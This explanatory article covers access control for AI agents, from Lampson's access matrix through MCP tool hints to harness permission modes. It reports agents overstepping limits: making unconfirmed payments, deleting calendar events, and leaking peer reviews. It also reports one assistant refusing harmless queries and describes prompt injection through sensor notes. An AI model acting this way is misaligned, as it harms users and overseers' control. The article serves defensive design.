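# Separating read-only monitoring from the power to act in permission models for AI agents

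## How AI agents act through tools, and how access control works

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model reads text and writes text, including requests to run named functions, such as a database query. The surrounding software carries out each request and feeds the result back to the model. Organisations now run agents on live systems, including critical infrastructure, and often want an agent to monitor a system without changing it. Whether this is possible depends on the permission model, which is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine what each program may do to each part of a system. Most of the ideas behind today's permission models go back to the early 1970s, when engineers had to stop people who shared a computer from damaging each other's work.

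A maintenance agent at a water pumping station might have three tools. The first reads the sensor history of each pump, which includes pressure, flow, motor current and notes that technicians have typed beside the readings. The second files a work order, which adds a job to the repair crew's queue. The third changes a pump setting, such as speed.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an engineer asks this agent why pump 2 has drawn more power since last week. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a text. It contains the station's standing instructions, the engineer's question and a description of each tool, with its name, a sentence on what it does and a schema of the arguments it takes. The model processes all of this as one stream and produces a continuation. Here the continuation is a tool call, a structured request that might look like this:

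`{"name": "read_sensor_history", "arguments": {"pump": 2, "days": 14}}`

So far the model has only produced a line of text, and nothing has happened at the station. The harness parses the line and sends the request to the sensor database with a credential, a secret key or token that identifies the caller. The database returns two weeks of readings. The harness converts them to text, adds them to the model's earlier input and runs the model again. The model may then output another tool call, perhaps to create a work order for a worn bearing, or a plain answer to the engineer, which ends the loop.

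The power to change anything therefore comes from the harness and its credentials. If one of those credentials allows writing to pump settings, a line of text that names the right tool can change a pump's speed, whatever led the model to produce it. Without that credential, the same line produces an error message.

Harness and tools often come from different makers, so they need a common format. The most widespread is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic popularised from November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls it the de facto standard. The project's announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Under MCP, a server offers tools, and a client inside the harness sends it a `tools/list` request to get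 a list of them. When the model picks one, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result, commonly as text.

Since the July revision, the protocol keeps no session between calls. This suits access control because a server can authorize each call using the credential sent with it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also lets a server vary the tool list with the caller's authorization, so that a caller with read-only rights sees only the reading tools. The tool's name is now sent in a header of the web request, so a gateway between client and server can block a call by name without opening the message body.

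MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. It requires servers to implement proper access controls, but whoever writes the server decides what those are. A server may also annotate its tools with hints about their behaviour, which a client must distrust unless it trusts the server. In May 2026 the NSA described many implementations that omitted authentication entirely. Others checked who was calling but did not separate permission to read a record from permission to create, update or delete one. An agent connected to such a server can use every tool it offers.

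### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, a conference paper from Xerox, supplied the notation that people still use to specify who may do what. He observed that friendly, infallible users could do without protection, but that real users and their programs are far from infallible.

Lampson's model has objects, which are the things that need protecting, and domains, which are contexts in which a program has certain powers. A table, the access matrix, connects them. Each row is a domain and each column an object. The cell where row *i* meets column *j* lists the kinds of access that domain *i* has to object *j*, such as "read" or "write", and an empty cell means no access. For the pumping station, with two people added for company, the matrix could look like this:

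| | Sensor history | Work-order queue | Pump settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Maintenance agent** | read | add | read, write |
| **Duty operator** | read, annotate | read, add, close | read, write |
| **Outside contractor** | annotate | read | |

When the harness sends a request to slow down pump 2, the software that controls access to the pump checks the cell in the agent's row and the last column, and rejects the request unless the cell contains "write". A read-only limit is a restriction meant to let an agent observe a system without changing it. The most direct way to impose one here is to delete "write" from that cell.

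Real access matrices are very large and mostly empty, so systems don't store them as tables. They can keep each column with its object as an access control list, such as a pump controller's list of everyone who may write to it, or keep each row with its domain as a set of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use the object it names. A token in a harness's configuration file works much like a capability, since whoever presents it gets access. An auditor can find everything an agent can touch by looking at the capabilities its harness holds, whereas with access control lists the auditor has to check every object. But removing the agent from the pump controller's list takes only one edit.

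Lampson also treated the right to edit the matrix as a kind of access within it. A domain with "owner" access to an object may add any entry to that object's column. If the maintenance agent owned the pump settings, deleting "write" from its row would achieve little, because the agent could restore it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get at the file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he can change the record of who has access, then whether he can change who may change it, and so on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, would block such changes by prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

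Few organisations set each permission individually. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches rights to roles, and each person or program has the rights of its assigned roles. Under attribute-based access control, each decision depends on rules about the properties of the caller, the object and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let a program change a pump's speed only while that pump is out of service. The five countries' guidance favours roles for agents, and its examples include a "Reader" and an "Actuator" with a clear boundary between them.

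### Which rights to grant

The matrix can express any policy, good or bad. Saltzer and Schroeder are still the usual authority on what should go in its cells. In a 1975 paper, they proposed eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

Under least privilege, the best known of these principles, every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it shortens investigations, because when somebody has misused a right, only the programs that held it need auditing. An agent whose job is to explain power consumption at a pumping station does not need the right to change pump speeds, so it should not have that right, however reliable the model seems.

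Giving an agent broad access is convenient, but it can let people misuse the agent, as a hypothetical case in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate shows. A company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install software patches. An insider then tells it to apply a patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover the logs, even though the insider has no authority over them. If the company had limited write access to the directories that patches change, the agent could not have altered the logs, however the insider phrased the request.

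Under a related principle, a system should deny any access that nobody has explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a user soon complains if an administrator forgets to permit something, but ordinary use may never reveal that the administrator forgot to forbid something. For the station, this favours listing the tools the agent may call rather than the tools it may not, especially when a supplier can add tools to the server later.

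Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. At the pumping station, the controller could require both a request from the agent and confirmation from the duty operator before accepting a new speed. This protection depends on keeping the keys apart. If the harness stores the operator's confirmation token next to its own, a single breach of the harness exposes both.

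### The check that every access must pass

A policy also needs something to enforce it. The standard for that comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report that James P. Anderson's firm and a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The panel worried that a user with a legitimate account could write programs to seize control of the operating system. As far as the panel knew, every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded.

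The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares a program's every attempt to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what it is allowed to do. The panel set three requirements for this mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its decisions are worthless. The system must invoke it on every access, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two requirements.

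Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a sort of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could verify.

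A language model does worse by the same measure, because nobody can completely analyse its billions of parameters and other text can sway it. An instruction such as "never change a pump setting" in the model's text may well reduce the number of bad calls, but the check has to sit outside the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built this way. It treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and it intercepts each security-sensitive action and tests it against written rules before the action takes effect. As with any reference monitor, the guarantee holds only if the rules match what the user really wants. If the agent's row still contains "write", for example, even a flawless monitor will let the agent change the pumps.

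A monitor also has limited information about where a request came from. Lampson's scheme depends on the system itself supplying the caller's name. When process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389 followed by those three numbers, and the sender cannot change the 6389. A sound credential identifies an agent in the same way. It establishes that the maintenance agent is calling the pump controller, but not whose words led the model to propose the call.

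Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction, though its author had no right to give one. It can appear in almost anything the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a note beside a sensor reading.

The outside contractor in the matrix has no access to pump settings and may only annotate the sensor history. But the agent reads those annotations, and if its own row includes "write" for the pump settings, a sentence in a note could lead it to change them. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Removing the agent's write permission prevents this, provided the check in front of the pumps meets Anderson's requirements and the harness holds no other credential that reaches them. The agent can still file work orders, though, and a crew will act on them. The engineer who asked about pump 2 may also slow it down by hand because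 of what the agent reported. This raises the question of whether an agent can be allowed to watch a system without being able to change it, and if so, what that guarantees.

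## What counts as reading and what counts as acting

A read-only limit needs a definition of change that settles borderline cases. For example, reading a sensor's history adds a line to a log file, and filing a work order alters one row in a database but may also send out a crew. Programmers and web engineers each defined reading long before AI agents existed, but both definitions omit something that matters for agents.

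### Command-query separation

Bertrand Meyer, a designer of programming languages, coined the term "command-query separation" for the rule that every function should be either a query or a command. *Command Query Separation* (Fowler, 2005) explains that a query returns a result without changing the system's observable state, while a command changes the state and returns nothing.

Let *s* be the state of the system before a call and *f(s)* the state after it. A query is a call for which *f(s) = s* for every *s*. A programmer can run a query twice, or leave it out, without affecting the rest of the program. At the pumping station, reading the pressure history of pump 2 is a query and setting the pump's speed is a command. A function that returned the pump's fault code and cleared it in the same step would be both, so under Meyer's rule the programmer would split it. If a monitoring agent used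 the combined function to read a fault code, it would also erase the code, and the next reader would not see it.

Some functions are hard to split. Auditing is perhaps the most common example, according to ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015). In some fields the law requires a record of every query, so every query has to write something. Strictly speaking, *f(s)* then never equals *s*, because the log has grown. But the change isn't observable to someone who reads the pressure history and can't see the log. A call is therefore a query only relative to some part of the world, which somebody has to choose.

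### Safe methods on the web

Each web request begins with a method, a word that specifies the operation the client wants. GET asks for a copy of a page, POST submits something for processing, and DELETE asks for a removal. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard for these methods, defines a method as "safe" if its meaning is essentially read-only. The client neither requests nor expects any change on the server, and reasonable use should cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET is safe in this sense, but POST and DELETE are not.

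This definition depends on what the client requests, regardless of the result. Most servers log every request, and a GET still counts as safe even if its log entry fills the disk and crashes the server. A click on an advertisement also counts as safe, even though it charges the advertiser's account. The client didn't request these effects, so it isn't accountable for them. Fielding (2002) had earlier argued on a mailing list that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, not its results, and that the implementation is at fault if somebody loses money. Under this rule, a read that adds to an audit log still counts as safe. But because the rule is about blame, a station manager can't use it to determine whether an agent's reading could stop a pump.

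The rule exists so that programs can fetch pages automatically without doing damage, which works only if websites follow it. In May 2005 Google had just released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, describes customers' reports that their pages in Backpack, one of the company's products, were disappearing. The accelerator was following Backpack's "delete" links, which worked by an ordinary GET. A login page did not keep the accelerator out, because it ran inside the user's own browser. The "are you sure?" dialogs that some developers had put behind such links did not stop it either, because it fetched the address without waiting for an answer. eWeek reported that a few users had complained of deleted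 accounts.

Programmers argued in the comments about who was at fault. Some cited the standard of the time, under which a GET request should only retrieve data. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard said "SHOULD NOT", which allows exceptions for good reasons, and that many developers had thought a login page was reason enough. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, made the same point by quoting the document that defines "SHOULD NOT". The current standard is stricter. If an address such as "page?do=delete" selects an unsafe action, the site's owner must disable that action for safe methods such as GET.

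An agent that browses the web is in much the same position as the accelerator. If its harness permits only GET requests, the agent is read-only on servers whose developers followed the rule, but it may still delete things on other servers. The confirmation dialog failed because it sat in the browser, where a program could bypass it, a flaw that Anderson's panel would have recognised.

A request that only reads can also be mistaken for one that acts. A long or complicated question doesn't fit well into a web address, so developers often send it by POST, and a gateway can't tell from the POST method that the request only reads. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a method for this case in June 2026. A QUERY request carries the question in the message body and is marked as safe by its method. If the sensor database accepted QUERY requests, the station's gateway could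 allow the agent's complicated queries and still block every POST.

### Four effects instead of two

"Read or act" is also too coarse for agents because it puts adding an item to a shopping cart in the same class as paying for it. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) distinguish four effects a tool can have. Their test environment, EffectWorld, simulates an office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks, and each tool has a declared effect.

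| Effect | What the call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pure** | computes a result from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | skip it if the value is known |
| **Read** | looks at state and changes nothing | find events, list emails | don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| **Write** | changes state in a way that someone can correct later | move an event, complete a task | read the state first |
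| **Destructive** | makes a change that nobody can take back | delete an event, send an email | propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email belongs in the last row, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because deleting the message doesn't help once the recipients have read it. Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write calls from destructive ones by consequence rather than mechanism, so a call is destructive if it removes data, reaches other people or moves money. In the notation above, a change is irreversible if no later series of calls leads from *f(s)* back to *s*, and *s* has to include what people outside the computer have seen.

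Each tool also has a flag for idempotence, which means that making a call twice leaves the same state as making it once, or *f(f(s)) = f(s)*. "Set pump 2 to 1,200 revolutions per minute" is idempotent, and "raise pump 2 by 50" is not. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the harness can't determine whether the pump received the command, and it can safely resend only an idempotent one. Frontier models handle this badly. In a 2026 study by Jiapeng Li that Kovalenko and Redchych cite, agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 percent of episodes in which the first attempt was still under way or the request had arrived twice. An idempotent call can still do damage, such as deleting a record.

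The last declaration is a footprint, a list of the resources that a call reads and writes, with blanks that the call's arguments fill. The footprint for reading the history of pump 2 would have one entry under "reads" and none under "writes". The word "observable" left it to judgement which resources count, whereas a footprint requires the toolmaker to write them down. The toolmaker can leave the server's own log off the list.

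With these declarations, software can check an agent's conduct without a human or a second model as judge. Kovalenko and Redchych call a sequence of calls effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

- every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed;
- the agent repeats no write that isn't idempotent;
- the agent reads the state it is about to change before each write.

A program replays the recorded calls and tests them against the declarations.

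#### How far learned caution carries

Kovalenko and Redchych then tried to train this conduct into small language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on about 21,000 examples. Nearly 6,000 of these were model solutions to office tasks, and the rest were public examples of tool use. They tested it on 498 new office tasks of familiar kinds, 775 harder ones and 547 tasks in an online shop. None of the shop's 17 tools had appeared in training. The model's standing instructions stated the rules, including one to confirm before any irreversible action.

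On familiar tasks, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. The first trained version made none, and success rose from 53 to 99 percent. In the shop, success also rose, from 74 percent to 79 percent for that version and 83 percent for one trained on cleaner data. But the two trained versions paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 37 and 24 times, compared with 7 times for the original model. In the 28 tasks that involved buying something, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19, and they could pay again when the user objected to the wording of the answer.

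This is probably because the models had learned to ask before using certain tools, which they recognised by name, rather than before irreversible actions in general. Their input had never included the declarations of effect. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this by writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, and the fall in violations per task was not statistically significant. Training on pairs of good and bad actions reduced unconfirmed calls to 5, but success in the shop fell by 17 points.

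Three other small models showed the same pattern, with 1 or 2 unconfirmed calls before training and between 6 and 45 after it. This evidence is weaker because the untrained versions completed only 8 to 14 percent of the shop tasks and may have avoided bad purchases mainly because they made few purchases at all. No model in the study had more than four billion parameters, so larger ones may generalise better. For a station that expects its supplier to add tools, the results still support enforcing the four effects in software outside the model. The Model Context Protocol's tool hints can describe these effects, but software still has to enforce any limits on them.

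### Can a read-only agent do harm?

The argument for treating a read-only agent as harmless is that an agent can do harm only by changing something in the world, and read-only calls change nothing.

The conclusion follows only if "change" means the same thing in both premises. If it means a change to the monitored system, such as its records and pump settings, the second premise is true of a well-built tool, but the first is false because people can suffer harm while the system stays unchanged. If it means a change to anything, including what people know and do, the first premise is far more plausible, but the second is false because the purpose of reading is to change what the reader knows. Five cases show how reading can lead to harm without changing the monitored system.

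#### Requests that carry data out

The station might give its agent a tool for fetching web pages to look up pump manuals. Each fetch reads a page, but it also sends the other server an address, which may contain anything the model put there, including station data. Fielding warns that a form that builds an address from what a user typed may expose sensitive data, and Reschke and colleagues note that addresses are more likely than the contents of a request to end up in logs. Moving the data into the body of a QUERY request would keep it out of some logs, but the other server would still receive it.

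Under Kovalenko and Redchych's test, a fetch that sends data to an outside party is destructive because nobody can recall the data. The same tool only reads when it is limited to a library of manuals on the station's own network. Whether a call is read-only or destructive can therefore depend on its arguments, and the solution is to set the list of permitted destinations outside the model.

#### Records that the wrong person sees

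A read can do damage even if no data leaves the organisation. Platonov and Turner (2026), in *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, describe an assistant named Ocean at the software consultancy Evil Martians. Employees asked Ocean questions in plain language, and it answered by querying the company's internal database in SQL, the standard database language. Its query tool accepted a single SELECT, the SQL command that retrieves data, and rejected commands that update or delete. This seemed sufficient while most of the data was open to the whole company.

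Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same database, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. The developers tested this on demonstration data by asking for all active review assignments, including feedback and scores. Ocean returned them along with the reviewers' names, which nobody had asked for. Platonov and Turner write that the leak, like the query, was read-only. No attacker or planted instruction was involved. Ocean was still a confused deputy, because it answered an employee's question with the application's access to the database instead of the employee's own.

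The repair kept the read-only limit and added a second one. For each table, ordinary program code now sets which rows Ocean may return to the current user and which columns it may show. Ocean has no access to tables without these rules. When the developers repeated the test, Ocean returned two assignments, without feedback or scores. For a while it also refused harmless questions that contained the word "all". The developers fixed this without changing the access rules, by explaining in Ocean's instructions that "all" meant everything the user was allowed to see.

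In security terms, read-only access protects the integrity of data by preventing improper changes, but it does not protect confidentiality. A leak is also harder to reverse than many writes, because an administrator can restore an altered score from a backup but cannot make a colleague who has read a score forget it.

#### Queries that slow the system

Reading uses computing resources that other tasks may need. One commenter on the Signal v. Noise post pointed out that Web Accelerator could hurt even sites that followed every rule, because fetching pages nobody had requested multiplied the load on their servers. An agent that reads in a loop can also multiply the load. Ten years of readings at one per second come to about 315 million for each sensor. If the operators' screens use the same database, an agent that requests all of those readings could delay an alarm without changing any values.

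Platonov and Turner capped Ocean's answers at 500 rows, but a database may still have to search millions of rows to find those 500. They also wrote a five-second time limit but had to leave it off because of a fault in the database software. They accepted this for an internal tool but advised that anything open to customers must have a time limit. By definition, reasonable use of a safe method places no "unusual burden" on the server, but a model may not know what is reasonable for a particular database.

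#### Passwords among the data

Some data gives its reader the power to act. A password, for example, is a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. If a technician has typed the pump controller's password into a note beside a sensor reading, an agent with "read" on the sensor history can also read the password. The agent may then be able to change the pump settings, even though its cell under "pump settings" is empty.

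Whether the agent could use the password depends on its other tools. The three tools at the station give it nowhere to enter one, but a tool that runs arbitrary programs would. The agent might also repeat the password in an answer to someone who can use it. Ocean's first version could read the application's settings table, and the developers now plant a dummy secret there and test that it never appears in an answer. A station can reduce the risk by keeping credentials out of everything the agent can read, and by having the pump controller accept commands only from machines that don't run the agent.

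#### Advice that people follow

Suppose the agent only reads, and then recommends slowing pump 2 to 900 revolutions per minute. The duty operator slows the pump without looking at the readings. The recommendation was wrong, and a tank overflows.

A defender of the no-harm argument can say that the operator did this, and that a faulty gauge could have caused the same accident without anyone calling the gauge a control. That fairly describes who had the authority, but it doesn't help the manager who wants to prevent the overflow. An operator who carries out every recommendation unexamined in effect gives the agent the operator's own row of the access matrix. If the operator does check the readings, the station has a second key of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Whether a station has this second key depends on its operators having the time and information to disagree with the agent,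 and no setting in the permission model determines that.

The agent can also cause harm by reporting that all is well while a bearing is failing. Neither the agent nor the operator changes anything in that case, so the first premise is false even on its broadest reading.

If a read-only limit works, and the agent can't read a password that would let it bypass the limit, the agent can't do harm by changing the system directly. This holds whether the harm would have come from a model's error or from an instruction planted by an outsider. The agent can still disclose information, put load on the system and exert influence through people, and each of these risks needs its own control.

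### The station's three tools

An actuating call is any write or destructive call, meaning one that changes a system, reaches another party, or moves money or machinery. Two of the maintenance agent's three tools make such calls.

| Tool | Effect | Idempotent? | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Read sensor history** | read | yes | nothing in the station's records or machinery |
| **File a work order** | write until the crew sees it, then destructive | no | the queue and the crew's day |
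| **Change a pump setting** | destructive | yes, if it sets a fixed value | the pump, the pipes and the water level |

The first tool counts as reading even though the database logs each request. It can still disclose data or slow the database, so it needs limits on which records it returns and how long a query may run.

Changing a pump setting isn't always correctable, even though the agent can restore the old speed, because an abrupt change of flow can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst one. Since permissions are classed by consequence, the station should class this tool by the worst result that a permitted setting could cause. "Write" would be a defensible label if the controller accepted only small, slow changes within a range that engineers had found harmless.

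Work orders are the hardest to classify. Kovalenko and Redchych class creating a calendar event as a write, even though a meeting involves other people, and sending an email as destructive, so their distinction leaves some room for judgement. A work order that nobody has opened is like the calendar event because a clerk can cancel it, but once a crew has driven out and taken a pump apart, it is more like the email. Filing the same order twice may also send two crews. An agent that can file work orders is therefore not read-only, even though it can't operate a pump itself. If a dispatcher reviewed each new order before the crew saw it, filing one would be a correctable write.

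## Labels, credentials and other places to enforce a read-only limit

A "read-only" label is a statement by whoever wrote the tool, whereas an account without write permission blocks writes even if that statement is wrong. The difference goes unnoticed until the tool tries to write. Suppose the supplier of the station's sensor database labels its query tool "read-only", then ships an update that also clears old fault codes. If the label were the only safeguard, the tool would delete the codes. But if the database administrator had given the tool an account without write permission, the first attempt to delete a code would produce an error.

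### Four hints and a dispute about trust

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had such labels since March 2025, in the form of four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool. In March 2026, its maintainers explained on their blog what a client should assume when a hint is missing.

| Hint | Question | If missing | Possible use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **readOnlyHint** | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | no | skip the confirmation dialog |
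| **destructiveHint** | If it changes things, can it do more than add to them? | yes | warn the user first |
| **idempotentHint** | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no | retry after a failure |
| **openWorldHint** | Does it deal with outside parties? | yes | distrust what it returns |

These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so if a toolmaker forgets the hints, the result should be extra dialogs rather than silent damage. The last hint can be hard to set. For example, the sensor database's supplier might reasonably answer "no" because the database sits on the station's own network, even though an outside contractor types notes into it.

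Reviewers of the original proposal disagreed about whether hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought hints would be very useful if a client could trust them, but wondered what a client would do with hints it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. The compromise was that clients must distrust hints by default, but each client decides how much to rely on them.

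One reasonable policy is to act on an untrusted hint only when it calls for more caution. If a server falsely marks a tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary dialog, but if it falsely marks one as read-only, the user may lose files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a rule of this kind, under which a tool marked destructive always requires approval, even if the server has also marked it read-only.

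The maintainers now suggest five questions for anyone proposing a new hint, the last of which is whether the proposal is "a hint or a contract". A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If a label is useful only when it is true, it needs to be a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the network transport or the runtime. A read-only limit is a contract by this test, because a "read-only" label on a tool that writes gives no protection.

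Some servers offer a read-only limit themselves. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that withholds its write tools, and about 17 percent of users turn it on. The maintainers describe this mode as the closest thing in production to filtering tools by their hints, which no MCP client let users do at the time.

### How much the hints tell a client in practice

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted how servers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied MCP's official registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers, and requested tool lists from the 9,234 with a network address. About half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of these tools, so the census covers what servers declare rather than what their tools do.

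Of these tools, 74 percent had at least one hint and 62 percent had all four. But one publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 53 percent had at least one hint and 30 percent had all four. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a lower share in another sample, where 325 of 1,856 tools used annotations.

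The hint about destruction applies only to tools not marked read-only. Only 12.9 percent of tools carried it where it applied, and 3.1 percent were marked as able to destroy something. Leaving out the big publisher barely changes these two figures, but it matters for a station that blocks every tool not marked read-only. Outside that publisher's catalogue, the rule would block at least 47 percent of tools because they have no hints, including many that probably do only read.

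Even a complete set of hints leaves out information a careful client needs. If the connection drops just after the agent files a work order, the client can't learn from the hints how to check whether the order arrived or how to cancel it. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which such partial failures leave the world in the wrong state, and conclude that the hints don't fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent them.

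Clients also ignore many of the hints they receive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect models to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether an ordinary call went ahead. Some asked the user for approval regardless of the marking, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default.

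Yao and colleagues then paired 25 of the applications with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, nothing forced a human decision before the call ran. That share would fall to 5.4 percent if every application asked about any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, as the pessimistic defaults suggest. The remaining cases are destructive tools whose makers labelled them as safe. The sample also missed many destructive tools, and including them would raise the 5.4 percent to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 applications. Users would also see more confirmation dialogs. For tools that only looked destructive to the researchers' software, applications would ask in 82.6 percent of pairs, up from 32.5 percent.

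### The harness's permission mode

The harness is the nearest place to enforce a limit. Most harnesses for coding agents have permission modes, settings that determine which calls run, which need approval and which fail. Anthropic says that its coding agent, Claude Code, enforces these rules itself and that instructions in a prompt don't change what it allows.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with four modes:

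- **read-only** allows reading and searching, and denies any tool without a read-only flag;
- **workspace-write** allows controlled edits inside a project, asks about broad shell or network actions, and denies destructive commands;
- **full-access** allows ordinary actions but keeps some checks for high-risk ones;
- **plan** allows planning and safe inspection, and denies changes to files, memory and tasks.

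For each proposed call, Agentao returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". It first denies anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions. In read-only mode, it then denies every tool that lacks the flag before it consults the rules set by the user or the host application. A broad "allow" rule therefore can't permit a write that read-only mode has denied.

But if someone sets the flag wrongly on even one tool, a write can get through. Jin and colleagues write that they don't trust descriptions from outside servers, but the test still depends on a flag that someone must set for each tool. A station using Agentao would need to know who sets it.

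Claude Code has six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* summarises by what runs without asking the user.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
| --- | --- |
| **Manual** | reads only |
| **Accept edits** | reads, file edits and common file commands |
| **Plan** | reads, plus commands that a classifier approves, where available |
| **Auto** | everything, with background safety checks |
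| **Don't ask** | only tools approved in advance |
| **Bypass permissions** | everything |

The classifier is a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. As of late November 2026, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation. Anthropic warns that this mode doesn't guarantee safety.

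Plan mode looks most like a read-only limit, because Claude researches and proposes changes without making them, but it can still run shell commands to explore. By default, the classifier judges these commands if auto mode is available, and if not, the user must approve any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. A write can therefore get through if the classifier misjudges a command or the user approves one carelessly. If the terminal session was started with bypass mode available, planning commands run with neither check and edits aren't blocked, so only the model's own restraint prevents changes. A deny rule is a better way to rule out a particular tool, because it holds in every mode.

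In Codex, an approval policy determines when the agent requests approval, and a sandbox determines what a command can reach. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for the sandbox: one lets commands read but not write, one also allows writes inside the project and in temporary folders, and one removes the restrictions. The operating system enforces the profile. Under the read-only profile, a command can't create, change, rename or delete a file, even if the model or the user judged the command harmless. A local write can succeed only if the sandbox fails or somebody approves an exception. An operator can rule out exceptions by setting the approval policy to "never".

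The profiles cover only commands that run on the user's machine. MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have separate controls. If an engineer at the station put Codex in its read-only profile and then connected the pump tool through MCP, the profile would prevent Codex from editing a text file but not from changing a pump's speed.

### A policy on the server's side

Each user can configure a harness differently, so an organisation may prefer a check that no user can switch off. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes one for tools on Google's own MCP servers. An administrator attaches a deny policy to a project, a folder or the whole organisation. On each tool call, the system checks whether the tool is marked read-only. If it is marked as not read-only or has no mark, the call fails and the client receives an error.

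The label this policy relies on differs from a hint sent by an unknown server because Google supplies both the tool and the check, and the customer already trusts Google with the data. A write could still get through if Google labelled a tool wrongly. The policy also checks only MCP calls, so an agent with a shell and a credential that allows writes could change the data through the service's ordinary interface. The policy doesn't cover servers that Google doesn't run, or some that it does, such as the one for Resource Manager.

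Hiding write tools from a model makes it less likely to propose calling them, but the server or gateway must still refuse such calls, because the model can name a tool that isn't on its list. In Agentao, likewise, a host application can shorten the list the model sees, but the permission check still enforces the limit.

### Permissions for each resource

A check on the tool's name is often too coarse. If the station wants the agent to adjust only one spare pump, such a check can only allow changes to every pump or to none. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes a framework in which each permission combines an action with a set of resources. Applications arrange their resources in a tree, like folders in a file system. In a calendar, "read" on `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` would cover one day's events, and replacing the 15 with a question mark would cover the whole month.

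The framework intercepts each call an agent makes and queries the application for the permissions the call needs. It then subtracts the permissions the user has granted, one at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the maintenance agent requests the histories of pumps 1, 2 and 3 but has permission to read only the first two. Pump 3 remains after the subtraction, so the call fails. The framework repeats the calculation for each action, so permission to read doesn't allow the agent to write. An application may also separate "create" from "write", so that the agent can file new work orders but can't alter or close existing ones.

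Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted, whether the danger is malice or misunderstanding. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar and the agent deletes events to make room, which it couldn't do with read-only permission.

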